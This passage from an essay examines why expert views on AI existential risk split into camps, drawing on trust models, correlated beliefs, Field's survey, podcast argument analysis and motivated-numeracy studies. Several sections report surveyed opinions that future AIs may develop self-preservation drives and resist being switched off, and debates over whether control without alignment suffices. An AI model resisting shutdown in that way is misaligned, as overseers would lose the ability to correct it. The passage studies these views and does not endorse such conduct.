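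Singer and colleagues argue that the coherence-minded rule is rational for people with limited memories. Their example is Ada, who can hold only four reasons in memory. She has reasons of weight 6 and 7 for a claim and of weight 6 and 8 against it, so she leans against it by 1. She then gets a new reason of weight 5 for the claim, so she should now lean towards it by 4. If she forgets the weakest reason, she loses the new one and returns to a view that she has just seen to be wrong. Under the coherence-minded rule, she instead forgets the reason of weight 6 against the claim and keeps her new view.

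She then leans towards the claim by 10, although all the reasons she has heard support it by only 4. If another reason of weight 7 against the claim arrives, the reasons together weigh 3 against it, but Ada still accepts the claim and forgets the new reason. Haley avoided this problem by keeping her credence when she forgot the letters of each puzzle. Ada could keep a running total too, though she might then count a reason again whenever somebody repeated it. The coherence-minded rule puts Ada on the right side of the claim at the moment she forgets, but it makes her overconfident and harder to correct.

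In *Multi-Option Polarization*, Assaad distinguishes models in which people interpret the same evidence differently from models like this one, in which they end up with different evidence. He also describes simulations with Hahn in which everyone interprets evidence correctly and forgets nothing, but passes on only the strongest evidence. These groups also polarize, especially when each person talks to few others.

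### What this predicts about AI risk

In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, people who doubt that B is better do not test it. This fits the dispute over AI well, because people who doubt that AI is dangerous seldom spend their careers testing for danger. Most of the evidence about danger therefore comes from people whom sceptics have some reason to discount.

The model fits the actual distances between experts less well. LeCun and Yampolskiy are nearly 100 percentage points apart and would ignore each other at any m noticeably above 1. But in the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert and the median superforecaster were only about ten points apart on the probability of a catastrophe by 2100. Even at m = 3, the highest value in the simulations, people that close would give each other's evidence 70% of its full weight. If the groups had strong evidence to share, they should have converged far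 more than they did. For the model to explain this result, mistrust would have to depend on distance in log-odds, or on which camp someone belongs to. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) comes closer to the second option by giving scientists several beliefs at once.

The models also predict that members of a camp will grow more alike, because they keep learning from one another. The tournament's estimates varied so widely that participants cannot have been following their peers very closely. Still, peers have some influence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study of people who disagreed, whether peers changed their estimates was a strong crux, meaning a question whose answer would substantially change someone's own estimate.

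People may follow their peers because they reasonably defer to what those peers know or because they want to fit in, and an experiment could help to tell which. Researchers could show people the same safety result and randomly vary whether its author is a known sceptic or a known worrier. If readers discount the other camp only because they doubt its reliability, the author's camp should matter much less once they have the raw data and the author's forecasting record. Researchers could also vary whether people see their peers' estimates, the reasons behind them, or both. Someone who understands all of a peer's reasons should learn little more from the estimate itself. If the estimate still sways people, and sways them more when their colleagues will see their answers than when they answer in private, they are probably trying to fit in.

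## Linked beliefs and the clustering of views on AI risk

An estimate of AI risk usually combines answers to several smaller questions, such as how capable AI will become and whether people could switch it off. If some people tend to give worrying answers to all of these questions and others tend to give reassuring ones, their estimates can cluster into a high group and a low group, even if nobody is extreme on any single question.

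### How six moderate answers can make two camps

Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps. Companies build AI that is more capable than people, it has goals of its own, those goals conflict with ours, nobody notices in time, attempts to switch it off fail, and the damage is catastrophic. Everyone gives each step a probability of either 0.9 or 0.3, on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, and at every step half of the population chooses 0.9. Multiplying six such numbers can give only seven results. How many people end up at each depends on how their answers go together:

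| Steps given 0.9 | Estimate of catastrophe | Answers unrelated | Correlation of 0.25 | Answers always go together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 9% | 18% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 23% | 16% | 0% |
| 3 | 2% | 31% | 13% | 0% |
| 4 | 6% | 23% | 16% | 0% |
| 5 | 18% | 9% | 18% | 0% |
| 6 | 53% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

The correlation is 0.25 when half of the population leans towards worry, half leans towards reassurance, and each person has a 75% chance of following their leaning at each step. Even this modest correlation produces two peaks, at 0.2% and 18%. When the answers are unrelated, the largest group is at 2% and hardly anyone is at either end.

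Readers couldn't tell these three populations apart from a survey that asked about each step separately and published only the totals, because every question splits people in half in all three. The average estimate does differ, rising from 4.7% when the answers are unrelated to 9.3% at a correlation of 0.25 and 27% when the answers always go together. In the population with peaks at 0.2% and 18%, a histogram of percentages would again hide the peaks, since 73% of the estimates are below 10%.

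The two peaks depend on everyone choosing between two numbers. If the answers instead followed a joint normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, a correlation of 0.25 would widen the spread of the final estimates by half but leave a single peak. Correlation produces separate camps only if people are already divided over whatever connects their answers.

### Links between people and links between steps

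Correlation across people is easy to confuse with dependence between the steps in one person's reasoning. Suppose Ruth's argument for catastrophe has six steps, and she thinks advanced AI is equally likely to be like an agent or like a tool. She gives each step a probability of 90% if it is like an agent and 30% if it is like a tool, so she would give any single step 60%. Multiplying 60% by itself for all six steps gives 4.7%, but her probability of catastrophe should be the average of 53% (0.9⁶) and 0.07% (0.3⁶), which is 27%.

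Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the wrong answer because Ruth's beliefs about the steps are linked. If the first step happened, her credence that AI is like an agent would rise from 50% to 75%, and her probability for the next step would rise from 0.6 to 0.75. In a population of people like Ruth, estimates would have a single peak at 27%. In the population whose answers always go together, 27% is the average, but nobody's estimate is close to it.

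### How beliefs come to go together

The most obvious reason answers go together is that people derive them from a deeper belief. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool has reason to expect both that it will have no goals of its own and that we can switch it off. Someone who thinks the world changes slowly will expect to have time to notice and fix problems.

Beliefs that start out unconnected can also become connected through evidence. Freeborn (2024), in *Rational factionalization for agents with probabilistically related beliefs*, simulates people who see the same evidence and, as in Jern and colleagues' networks, differ only in their starting credences. In one example, they wonder whether the air pressure is low and whether a barometer gives correct readings or systematically wrong ones. A reading of "low" has a probability of 90% if the pressure is low and the barometer is right, or if the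 pressure isn't low and the barometer is wrong. Otherwise it has a probability of 10%. Here is what one such reading does to four people who start at 70% or 30% on each question:

| | Pressure is low: before | Barometer is right: before | Pressure is low: after | Barometer is right: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 70% | 70% | 82% | 82% |
| Ben | 70% | 30% | 55% | 45% |
| Cora | 30% | 70% | 45% | 55% |
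| Dan | 30% | 30% | 18% | 18% |

Before the reading, you cannot predict what someone thinks of the barometer from what they think about the pressure. Afterwards, the two opinions have a correlation of 0.96 across the four people, and opinions on each are slightly more spread out. In Freeborn's simulation of 40 people with random starting credences, 20 pieces of evidence about the reading separated them into two clusters. With further questions about the type of barometer and whether that type is reliable, people separated into four clusters.

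A warning from AI safety researchers could have the same effect as the "low" reading, dividing people into those who trust the researchers and fear AI and those who do neither. This assumes that distrustful people expect the researchers to be systematically wrong, which seems odd. But fear and trust also become linked if distrustful people think only that the warnings are uninformative, with a 50% chance of a warning whether or not AI is dangerous. With the same four starting points, the correlation between fear and trust is then 0.68, although all four people become more worried, so opinions can become linked without belief polarization.

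Freeborn also argues that if people's opinions on the separate questions spread out under shared evidence, they should expect those opinions to become correlated. The proof uses a measure of how much two people's complete sets of probabilities differ, including how each person thinks the questions are related. People should expect this difference to shrink, on average, as they learn the same things. But under the definition Freeborn prefers, a population has factionalized if this difference shrinks while opinions on the separate questions move apart. The conclusion is therefore partly true by definition, and the simulations are better evidence that opinions become correlated across people.

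In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor show that trust can link opinions on unrelated questions. They extend their earlier model of mistrust by making how much one scientist discounts another's evidence depend on the distance between their opinions on all the questions at once.

Suppose Jill gives one claim a probability of 50% and an unrelated claim 90%. Ann gives them 80% and 90%, and Bob gives them 20% and 10%. Ann reports a result on the first claim that should triple Jill's odds, and Bob then reports one that should cut them to a third. The results cancel, so Jill should end up at 50%. If she discounts each report by the straight-line distance between her opinions and the sender's, she gives Ann's result 70% of its proper weight and Bob's only 7%, and ends up at 66%. If she compared only their opinions on the first claim, she would end up at 54%. Most of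 the shift therefore comes from her disagreement with Bob about the unrelated claim, which makes her almost ignore his result.

Trust like Jill's can be a sincere attempt to get things right. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information* (2024) argues that people may give their own side more credit because they infer that it is more likely to be right, not because they want to protect the group. The inference is reasonable when agreement on one question is a sign of good judgement on the other, but it is weaker when Jill cannot check the opinion she and Ann share.

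The two explanations predict different patterns across groups that developed separately. If trust alone connects two unrelated questions, the pairing of answers is accidental and should vary from group to group. If logic or evidence links the questions, the same answers should go together in every group. Researchers could test this by asking the same detailed questions of AI experts in countries whose experts seldom read one another.

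### Tools and agents in Field's survey

Field's survey shows which opinions about AI go together. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. Of the 111 participants, 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship in Cambridge that Field also attended. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field had taken the statements from 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

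| Statement (shortened) | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
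| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off bad AIs | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| AI researchers should worry about catastrophe | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who expected AIs to be tools without goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can turn off AIs that misbehave. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. The opposing "uncontrollable agent" view combines the belief that AIs will develop their own drives with concern about catastrophe. These beliefs were also related to when, if ever, people wanted AGI. Those who wanted it soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it.

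These clusters group statements, and the same correlations could appear if experts were spread evenly along a line from "tool" to "agent" instead of split into two groups. Many participants combined the two views. At least a fifth must have agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated, as 43% did, and that researchers should worry about them, as 77% did. Field draws the clusters using correlations of 0.25 or more. Correlations of that size would produce two peaks in the six-step example, but only if people were divided on each question in the same sharp way.

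Safety researchers were hardly more likely than other experts to expect AIs to have a drive for self-preservation, but they much more firmly rejected the idea that we can always turn AIs off. So a sceptic and a safety researcher may both expect an AI to try to protect itself, but disagree about whether it would succeed.

Field also asked how well participants knew some ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Another was scalable oversight, ways of supervising AI that still work when it is more capable than its supervisors. Among those who knew this idea well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

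Field suggests that scepticism may owe more to unfamiliarity with safety research than to disagreement with it, but the correlations are too weak to establish this. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at only −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, and about ten safety researchers who know the terms and reject the belief could account for much of that. Recalculating the correlation without them would show how much they contribute. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to learn the terms. The safety researchers, in turn, knew somewhat less about difficult machine learning concepts.

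In the same survey, each participant read one of four randomly assigned texts. Three warned about advanced technology and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant. If each opinion is supported by several others, we would expect one short text to change little. But only 87 people continued past this stage, or about 22 for each text, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. Field also warns that experts interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

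### Where the arguments part ways

To tell whether people use one opinion to support another, we need their arguments, since a correlation between the opinions does not show this. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, extracted arguments from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose guests have included both LeCun and Yampolskiy. Two language models broke each guest's remarks about AI into conclusions and the premises, stated or unstated, that support them, and a third model combined their outputs.

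On existential risk, the models compared the reasoning behind 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones, pair by pair. They looked for premises that could not both be true and asked whether each clash would disappear if the two sides settled another one. Those that would not are the root disagreements:

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
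| Causes and effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Disagreements about definitions make up the small remainder. Forecasts are more than twice as common among the root disagreements as among the premises, while facts are half as common. The pattern depends on the subject. In arguments about jobs, forecasts account for 48% of the root disagreements. In arguments about AI companions, values and definitions seem to matter more, though there were too few conclusions to be sure.

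The most useful result on the clustering of views is that many disagreements depend on others. Of the 19,499 clashes over existential risk, 6,738 would disappear if the two sides resolved another one. LeCun, for example, expects superintelligence to emerge gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and Yampolskiy does not. Four more of their disagreements depend on that one. They also disagree about whether well-behaved AIs could make other AIs' failures recoverable, and whether past success in countering new technologies is any guide to a risk that allows no second chance. Counting every clash would give seven disagreements between them, of which only three are root disagreements.

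Koçak and colleagues summarize the debate as a choice between design and emergence. Optimists argue that AI, which people design, will lack the drives that evolution gave to animals. Pessimists argue that AI's goals and abilities will emerge in ways its makers can't foresee. This is close to Field's contrast between tools and agents, which is encouraging because the two studies used quite different methods. Both results have limits, however. Podcast guests are not a sample of experts, and the arguments they give in public may not be the ones that convinced them. The thousands of clashes also come from the same 193 conclusions, reused in different pairs, which Koçak and colleagues allow for in their margins of error.

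### A disagreement that mostly concerns the long run

If a few beliefs support many others, opponents should agree on a good deal once they set those few aside. Two rival publications from April 2025 provide a test. *AI 2027* describes a future in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly transforms the world. *AI as Normal Technology* expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That July, some of the people behind them spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven points on which both sides agree.

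Both sides consider aligning AI with human values an unsolved problem. They would not let current AIs control critical systems, and they think a secret, rapid growth in AI's abilities would be dangerous. Most usefully, they agree about what would follow from each other's assumptions. Both use "strong AGI" for AI that can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will be a fairly normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the results will not be normal at all if somebody builds and deploys it within a decade.

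They disagree about whether that will happen. The *AI 2027* group thinks it more likely than not, because it expects AI to speed up its own development. Kapoor and Narayanan think that AI can reach such abilities only through feedback from the real world, which limits the pace. This difference leads to others. Both sides accept that people can control weaker AIs that are not fully aligned. But the *AI 2027* group expects such control to fail as AIs become far more capable than people, so it puts much more weight on solving alignment.

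Because the two sides agree about the near future, events in the next few years will do little to show which view is right. They also shared a forecast that has already failed. Both expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but by the autumn of 2026 AI systems were already proving open conjectures in mathematics. Kapoor and Narayanan write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views. The six-step example suggests a reason. If one belief determines most of the answers, people who change their minds about it will tend to switch from one set of views to the other rather than stop in between.

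### Whether a complete package is a warning sign

Philosophers disagree about what people should conclude when they find that they hold all the opinions of one camp. Joshi argues in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* that this should worry them if the opinions concern unrelated questions. His examples come from American politics, where people's views on the minimum wage and on policing have a correlation of 0.44, although the two questions have little to do with each other.

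Joshi compares this with a hard physics quiz. Physicists would mostly give the same answers, while everyone else would guess and their answers would be scattered, so the only cluster would be around the truth. A second cluster that gave the opposite answers would need an explanation, because ignorance alone doesn't make people consistently wrong. Someone who guesses on nine yes-or-no questions has a 1 in 512 chance of getting them all wrong. A partisan who is sure of being right about all nine has to believe that the other side is wrong about all nine. Joshi finds it more plausible that something other than the truth produced both clusters, and concludes that partisans should moderate their views.

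Hedden replies in *The Rational Partisan* with a model in which some people think for themselves and do slightly better than chance, while others copy an opinion leader on everything. Among the independent thinkers, the fully correct set of answers is more common than any other single set, so a cluster forms around the truth. Copying produces the other clusters. With ten questions and 60% accuracy on each, an independent thinker has only a 0.6% chance of being right about everything. For someone who learns that they belong to one of two clusters, and that one of the two is correct, that chance can rise to about 50%.

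Even if this reply is right, partisans who have no other evidence about which cluster is correct should moderate their views, lowering their confidence in each disputed answer from 60% to about 50%. The cluster around the truth may also be tiny, since independent thinkers would need to be 89% accurate on each question for 30% of them to get all ten right. Hedden accepts that this cluster may be too small for anyone to notice, in which case both large camps could be wrong about something.

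Joshi's argument applies only to unrelated questions. He gives the example of an engineer who uses the wrong figure for the moon's gravity to design a spacecraft. All her later calculations will be wrong because of that one mistake. The fewer principles a package of views rests on, the weaker the argument becomes, and for a package that follows from a single principle it adds nothing to the ordinary problem of disagreement. Hedden offers a useful test of whether two questions are unrelated. We set aside what we know about who believes what, and ask whether learning the answer to one question would change how probable we think each answer to the other is.

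The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* provides a package to test. The group behind *AI 2027* rejects six of its opponents' theses together:

- Advanced AI will spread slowly.
- There are strict limits to the speed of AI progress.
- Superintelligence is close to meaningless or impossible.
- Control is enough without alignment.
- We can give "speculative" risks a low priority.
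- We shouldn't prepare for risks that are not immediate enough.

The theses about speed limits, superintelligence and control are related. If AI can improve only at the pace of real-world feedback, it is less likely to become far more capable than people, and controlling it will be easier. The thesis that AI will spread slowly depends partly on how cautious people will be about using it. The last two theses concern how to act under uncertainty. Someone could expect slow progress and still want to prepare for fast progress, much as people buy insurance against fires they don't expect.

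By this count, about three separate principles support the six theses. Someone guessing the answers to three yes-or-no questions would get all three wrong one time in eight, so it wouldn't be very surprising if one camp were wrong about all of them. Joshi's argument therefore gives people who accept or reject the whole list some reason to doubt their views, but much less than it gives political partisans. Field's survey also suggests that logic has shaped the camps more than loyalty has. Opinions on whether AIs could have welfare that matters, which has little bearing on whether they are dangerous, barely correlated with the other opinions. The safety researchers scored a full point higher on this question than the academics, but the survey included very few safety researchers.

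A package with a single root has a different weakness, because doubt about the root affects every belief that depends on it. In the six-step example, suppose a sceptic gives each step a probability of 0.3 because AI is like a tool, but would give each step 0.9 if AI were like an agent. The sceptic's overall estimate is 0.07% if they are certain that AI is like a tool, but should be 2.7%, nearly forty times as high, if they are only 95% sure. A concerned person who is 95% sure that AI is like an agent only has to lower their estimate from 53% to 50%. To stay below 1%, the sceptic must be more than 98% sure that advanced AI will be like a tool.

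## Why the better informed can be further apart

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come mainly from unfamiliarity with safety research. If so, the camps should move closer together as people learn more. Research on other scientific disputes gives some reason to doubt that they will. On several questions that divide Americans by politics or religion, people with more scientific education disagree with one another more than people with less.

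### What surveys of scientific knowledge found

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, asked a representative sample of 1,540 American adults to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. They also tested respondents' knowledge of basic science and their numeracy, which is the ability to understand and use numbers. People with higher scores rated the risk very slightly lower, with correlations of −0.05 for science and −0.09 for numeracy. Many people assume that the public worries too little about climate change because it doesn't understand the science, but if that were so, people with higher scores should have rated the risk higher.

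These averages combined two opposite trends. Kahan and colleagues sorted respondents by values. "Hierarchical individualists", who accept social ranks and dislike collective interference, rated the risk 3.15 on average. "Egalitarian communitarians", who favour equality and collective action, rated it 7.4. Concern rose with test scores among the egalitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and fell among the individualists (−0.12). The gap between the groups on nuclear power also grew with test scores.

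These correlations are small. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of about 3 points, the gap is little more than a point wider among people who score one standard deviation above average than among those who score one standard deviation below, and the average gap is already over four points. The survey is much better evidence that knowledge doesn't close the gap than that it greatly widens it.

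Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, looked for the same pattern on six topics in the General Social Survey, a national survey of Americans, using answers from 2006 and 2010. For each topic, they tested whether the gap between liberals and conservatives was wider among people with more education:

| Topic | Respondents | Wider with general education | Wider with science courses | Wider with science quiz score |
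|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | 985 | yes | yes | yes |
| The Big Bang | 2,058 | yes | yes | no |
| Human evolution | 2,058 | yes | yes | yes |
| Climate change | 141 | no | yes | yes |
| Nanotechnology | 832 | no | no | no |
| Genetically modified foods | 835 | no | no | no |

Genetically modified foods were controversial, but opinions about them were unrelated to politics or religion. Religious fundamentalists thought less well of nanotechnology than religious liberals did, but education did not widen that difference. Drummond and Fischhoff suggest that religious groups had not publicized their positions on it enough for most members to know them.

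They offer several explanations for the pattern on the other four topics. Educated people may be better at defending what they want to believe, they may know better which side their community has taken, or their confidence may grow faster than their knowledge. Earlier studies give some support to the overconfidence explanation, since they found the same widening among people who merely thought they knew a lot about science. The survey cannot show which explanation is right, or whether education causes the widening at all. Some of its questions were also ambiguous. The one on evolution, for example, did not distinguish what respondents believed from what they thought scientists believed.

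### A table that is easy to misread

To find out how ability might widen a gap, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, ran an experiment with 1,111 American adults. Some participants read about an invented study of cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns:

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
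| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

They then had to say whether cities with a ban were more likely to see crime rise or fall than cities without one. The shortcut of comparing 223 with 75 in the top row, or with 107 in the left column, wrongly makes the ban look harmful. The right method is to compare proportions. Crime fell in 75 of the 298 cities with a ban (25%), but in only 21 of the 128 without one (16%), so these data favour the ban.

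Other participants saw the same numbers with the column labels swapped, so that the data counted against the ban. Two more groups saw the numbers presented as results for a skin cream that might cure a rash or make it worse. Overall, 59% of participants got the answer wrong.

On the skin cream, more numerate people did better whichever answer was right, and politics made no difference. On the gun ban, numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited the participant's politics. Kahan and colleagues estimated how much more often a person who got seven of nine numeracy questions right would read the table correctly than someone who got three right:

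| Participant | Data show that the ban | Advantage of high numeracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrat | reduces crime | 32 |
| Conservative Republican | increases crime | 21 |
| Liberal Democrat | increases crime | 11 |
| Conservative Republican | reduces crime | 3 |

The last two figures are not significantly different from zero. As a result, the most numerate partisans were the furthest apart. They were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data favoured their side than when it went against them, compared with 25 points among the less numerate. That 20-point difference has a margin of error of 16 points, so the effect could be large or very small.

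### Loyalty or background knowledge

Kahan attributes these results to identity-protective cognition, a kind of motivated reasoning that protects a person's standing in a group. Most factual questions don't trigger it. Americans don't divide politically over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example. But when a belief signals membership in a group, members who reject it can lose standing. A worker at an Oklahoma oil refinery who worries aloud about climate change may lose friends, while one person's opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate. Kahan concludes that it makes sense for each individual to believe what the group believes, though everyone is worse off when people do this. People with more ability have the same incentive and are better at reasoning their way to the group's belief, so they should end up further apart.

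The same pattern could arise without any wish to fit in, if more capable people bring more background knowledge to a question and that knowledge differs between groups. Suppose people pick up independent pieces of evidence about a claim, each of which multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5. In one community, 60% of the pieces favour the claim, and in the other, 40% do. Everyone starts out 50% confident in the claim. After five pieces, members will typically be at 60% in one community and 40% in the other. After 25, they will typically be at 88% and 12%. The better informed are much further apart, although everyone has counted each piece correctly. As in the example of the newsletters that reported only faults or only clean results, people should move back towards each other if they realize that their evidence is one-sided.

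Background knowledge cannot justify a wrong answer to the table task, because the question is only what the numbers show, but it can affect who checks the answer. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024), in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, point out that under Kahan's explanation, numerate people don't distort anything. A liberal who sees the table above gets an unwelcome answer from the shortcut, so she does the full calculation and finds that the data support the ban. A conservative gets a welcome answer from the same shortcut and stops there. They argue that the unwelcome answer gives the liberal a motive to reason, which is different from motivated reasoning.

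Surprise would have the same effect as a threat to identity. Suppose that nobody gets the answer right without calculating, and that everyone calculates 90% of the time when the quick answer surprises them and 30% of the time when it doesn't. Suppose also that numerate people get the right answer 80% of the time when they calculate, and less numerate people 30%. Numerate people will then be right 72% of the time when the quick answer surprises them and 24% of the time when it doesn't, a gap of 48 points. Less numerate people will be right 27% and 9% of the time, a gap of 18 points. The gap is wider for numerate people even though both groups choose when to calculate in the same way.

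Surprise may also solve a puzzle that Glüer-Pagin and Spectre raise about Kahan's explanation. Numerate people often did the calculation for the skin cream, even though nothing there threatened their identity. The absence of a threat therefore cannot explain why they skipped the calculation when the quick answer about guns was welcome. If they had no firm expectation about the cream, they had no reason to trust the quick answer, but a quick answer about guns that matched their beliefs would have seemed safe to accept.

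The two accounts make different predictions about people who share an opinion but not a party. If identity is responsible, a Democrat and a Republican who both doubt that gun bans work should still read the table differently, and the difference should grow with numeracy. If background beliefs are responsible, party should stop mattering once we account for those beliefs, and the pattern should appear on any subject where people have prior opinions, including skin cream.

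### What later experiments found

The original experiment could not test these predictions. Kahan and colleagues randomly assigned which conclusion the data supported, but they could not randomly assign political identity, and liberals and conservatives already had different beliefs about gun control. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, argue that studies of this kind often confound political identity with prior factual beliefs, so an apparent effect of loyalty may be an effect of what people already believed.

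A more basic problem is that the effect often fails to appear. Persson and colleagues' *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) had about 3,000 participants and found no general tendency for numeracy to increase the influence of politics. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues gave 1,114 people similar tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other pandemic topics. Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly in how often they were right.

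Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters had objected that failed replications used small convenience samples instead of representative ones. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand therefore recruited 2,355 people from a panel representative of the American population for *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), after checking with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. They used the original numbers and five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation.

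Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics. More numerate participants were right more often, but their advantage was the same whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the original topic, whether the answer suited their politics made a difference of 19 points among people with below-average numeracy and 2 points among the rest, though the gap between the two groups was not statistically significant.

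Stagnaro and colleagues also asked for people's prior beliefs. Taking these into account reduced the effect of political fit only from 9.3 to 8.1 points, and agreement with prior beliefs added a separate 6.1. So identity seems to affect how people read data, although some of the 8.1 points may reflect prior beliefs that were missed, since a single question measures them only roughly. Numeracy did not strengthen the effect of prior beliefs either. This counts against the background-knowledge account of the table task as much as against Kahan's, because both try to explain a gap that widens with numeracy, and this gap did not widen.

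*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024) reports a different result from 1,000 Americans. Numeracy did not significantly increase the effect of political identity, but it did increase the effect of prior opinion for both the skin cream and the gun ban, as the background-knowledge account predicts. However, Yu and Opfer had not planned this analysis, and part of the data is odd. On the skin cream, people were right only 37% of the time when the data agreed with their prior opinion, compared with 61% when the data contradicted it. The study by Stagnaro and colleagues deserves more weight because it is larger and more representative.

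Stagnaro and colleagues count one earlier independent success, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results, one of them from Persson and colleagues' study. The claim that numerate people use their skill selectively to protect their identity now has little support. The survey results are a separate matter, because none of these experiments tested whether educated liberals and conservatives disagree more about evolution or climate change. The example of the two communities shows how that could happen without anyone misreading a table. But Drummond and Fischhoff found that knowledge of the topic itself, which they could measure for climate change and nanotechnology, was unrelated to political polarization. This is only weak evidence against a background-knowledge explanation, because a short quiz on agreed facts doesn't measure how one-sided a person's other information is.

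### Whether knowledge divides people on AI risk

For AI risk to show the same pattern, well-informed people would have to disagree with each other more than poorly informed people do. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers and in Field's survey, people more familiar with the issues were similarly or slightly more concerned. These findings are about the level of concern, so they don't show whether opinions are more spread out among the better informed. The spread should be compared in log-odds rather than percentage points.

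A study of a Harvard audience in March 2026 is the closest thing to a test of how knowledge affects people's response to the arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is by Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. Soares spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience then asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 estimated the risk both before and after, using seven brackets. The median rose from the 40–60% bracket to the 60–80% one. Afterwards, participants also said how much they had previously heard or read about the arguments:

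| Previous exposure | People | Moved up | Did not move | Moved down | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing at all. The overall trend is clear, and it is what we should expect from people who reason well. Someone who already knows an argument has taken it into account, and should not count it again when a speaker repeats it.

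The reversal among the self-described experts is much less certain, because only two of the ten changed their minds, both downward. If an expert who changes their mind is equally likely to move up or down, both will move down a quarter of the time. The fact that no expert moved up also doesn't show that experts differ from the people who had heard a great deal. If each expert had the same 22% chance of moving up as that group, there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten would. Kestin and Soares call the result tentative and speculate that experts were better placed to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the suggestion that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing.

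The study also found no sign of belief polarization, since starting estimates did not significantly predict who moved. The talk did create a difference between newcomers and people who already knew the arguments. Prior exposure to the arguments had no significant correlation with people's estimates before the talk, but afterwards the correlation was −0.25. In this audience, more familiarity went with less concern, the opposite of Field's result. However, the newcomers are an unusual comparison group, because they chose to hear a talk with that title and had just heard it, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

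"Expert level" in this survey meant a lot of exposure to arguments that AI could threaten humanity, so a philosopher who had never trained a model could qualify while a leading machine learning researcher might not. If knowledge of safety arguments and knowledge of machine learning push estimates in opposite directions, together they could produce the whole pattern.

Suppose that everyone starts at 5%, that each year spent on safety arguments doubles a person's odds of catastrophe, and that each year of machine learning work halves them:

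| Experience | Estimate |
|---|---|
| One year of safety | 9.5% |
| One year of machine learning | 2.6% |
| Four years of safety | 46% |
| Four years of machine learning | 0.3% |
| Two years of each | 5% |

A survey that combined both kinds of experience into a total number of years would find the most experienced people furthest apart, even though each kind affects everyone in the same way. Measuring the two kinds separately would show that each has a consistent effect.

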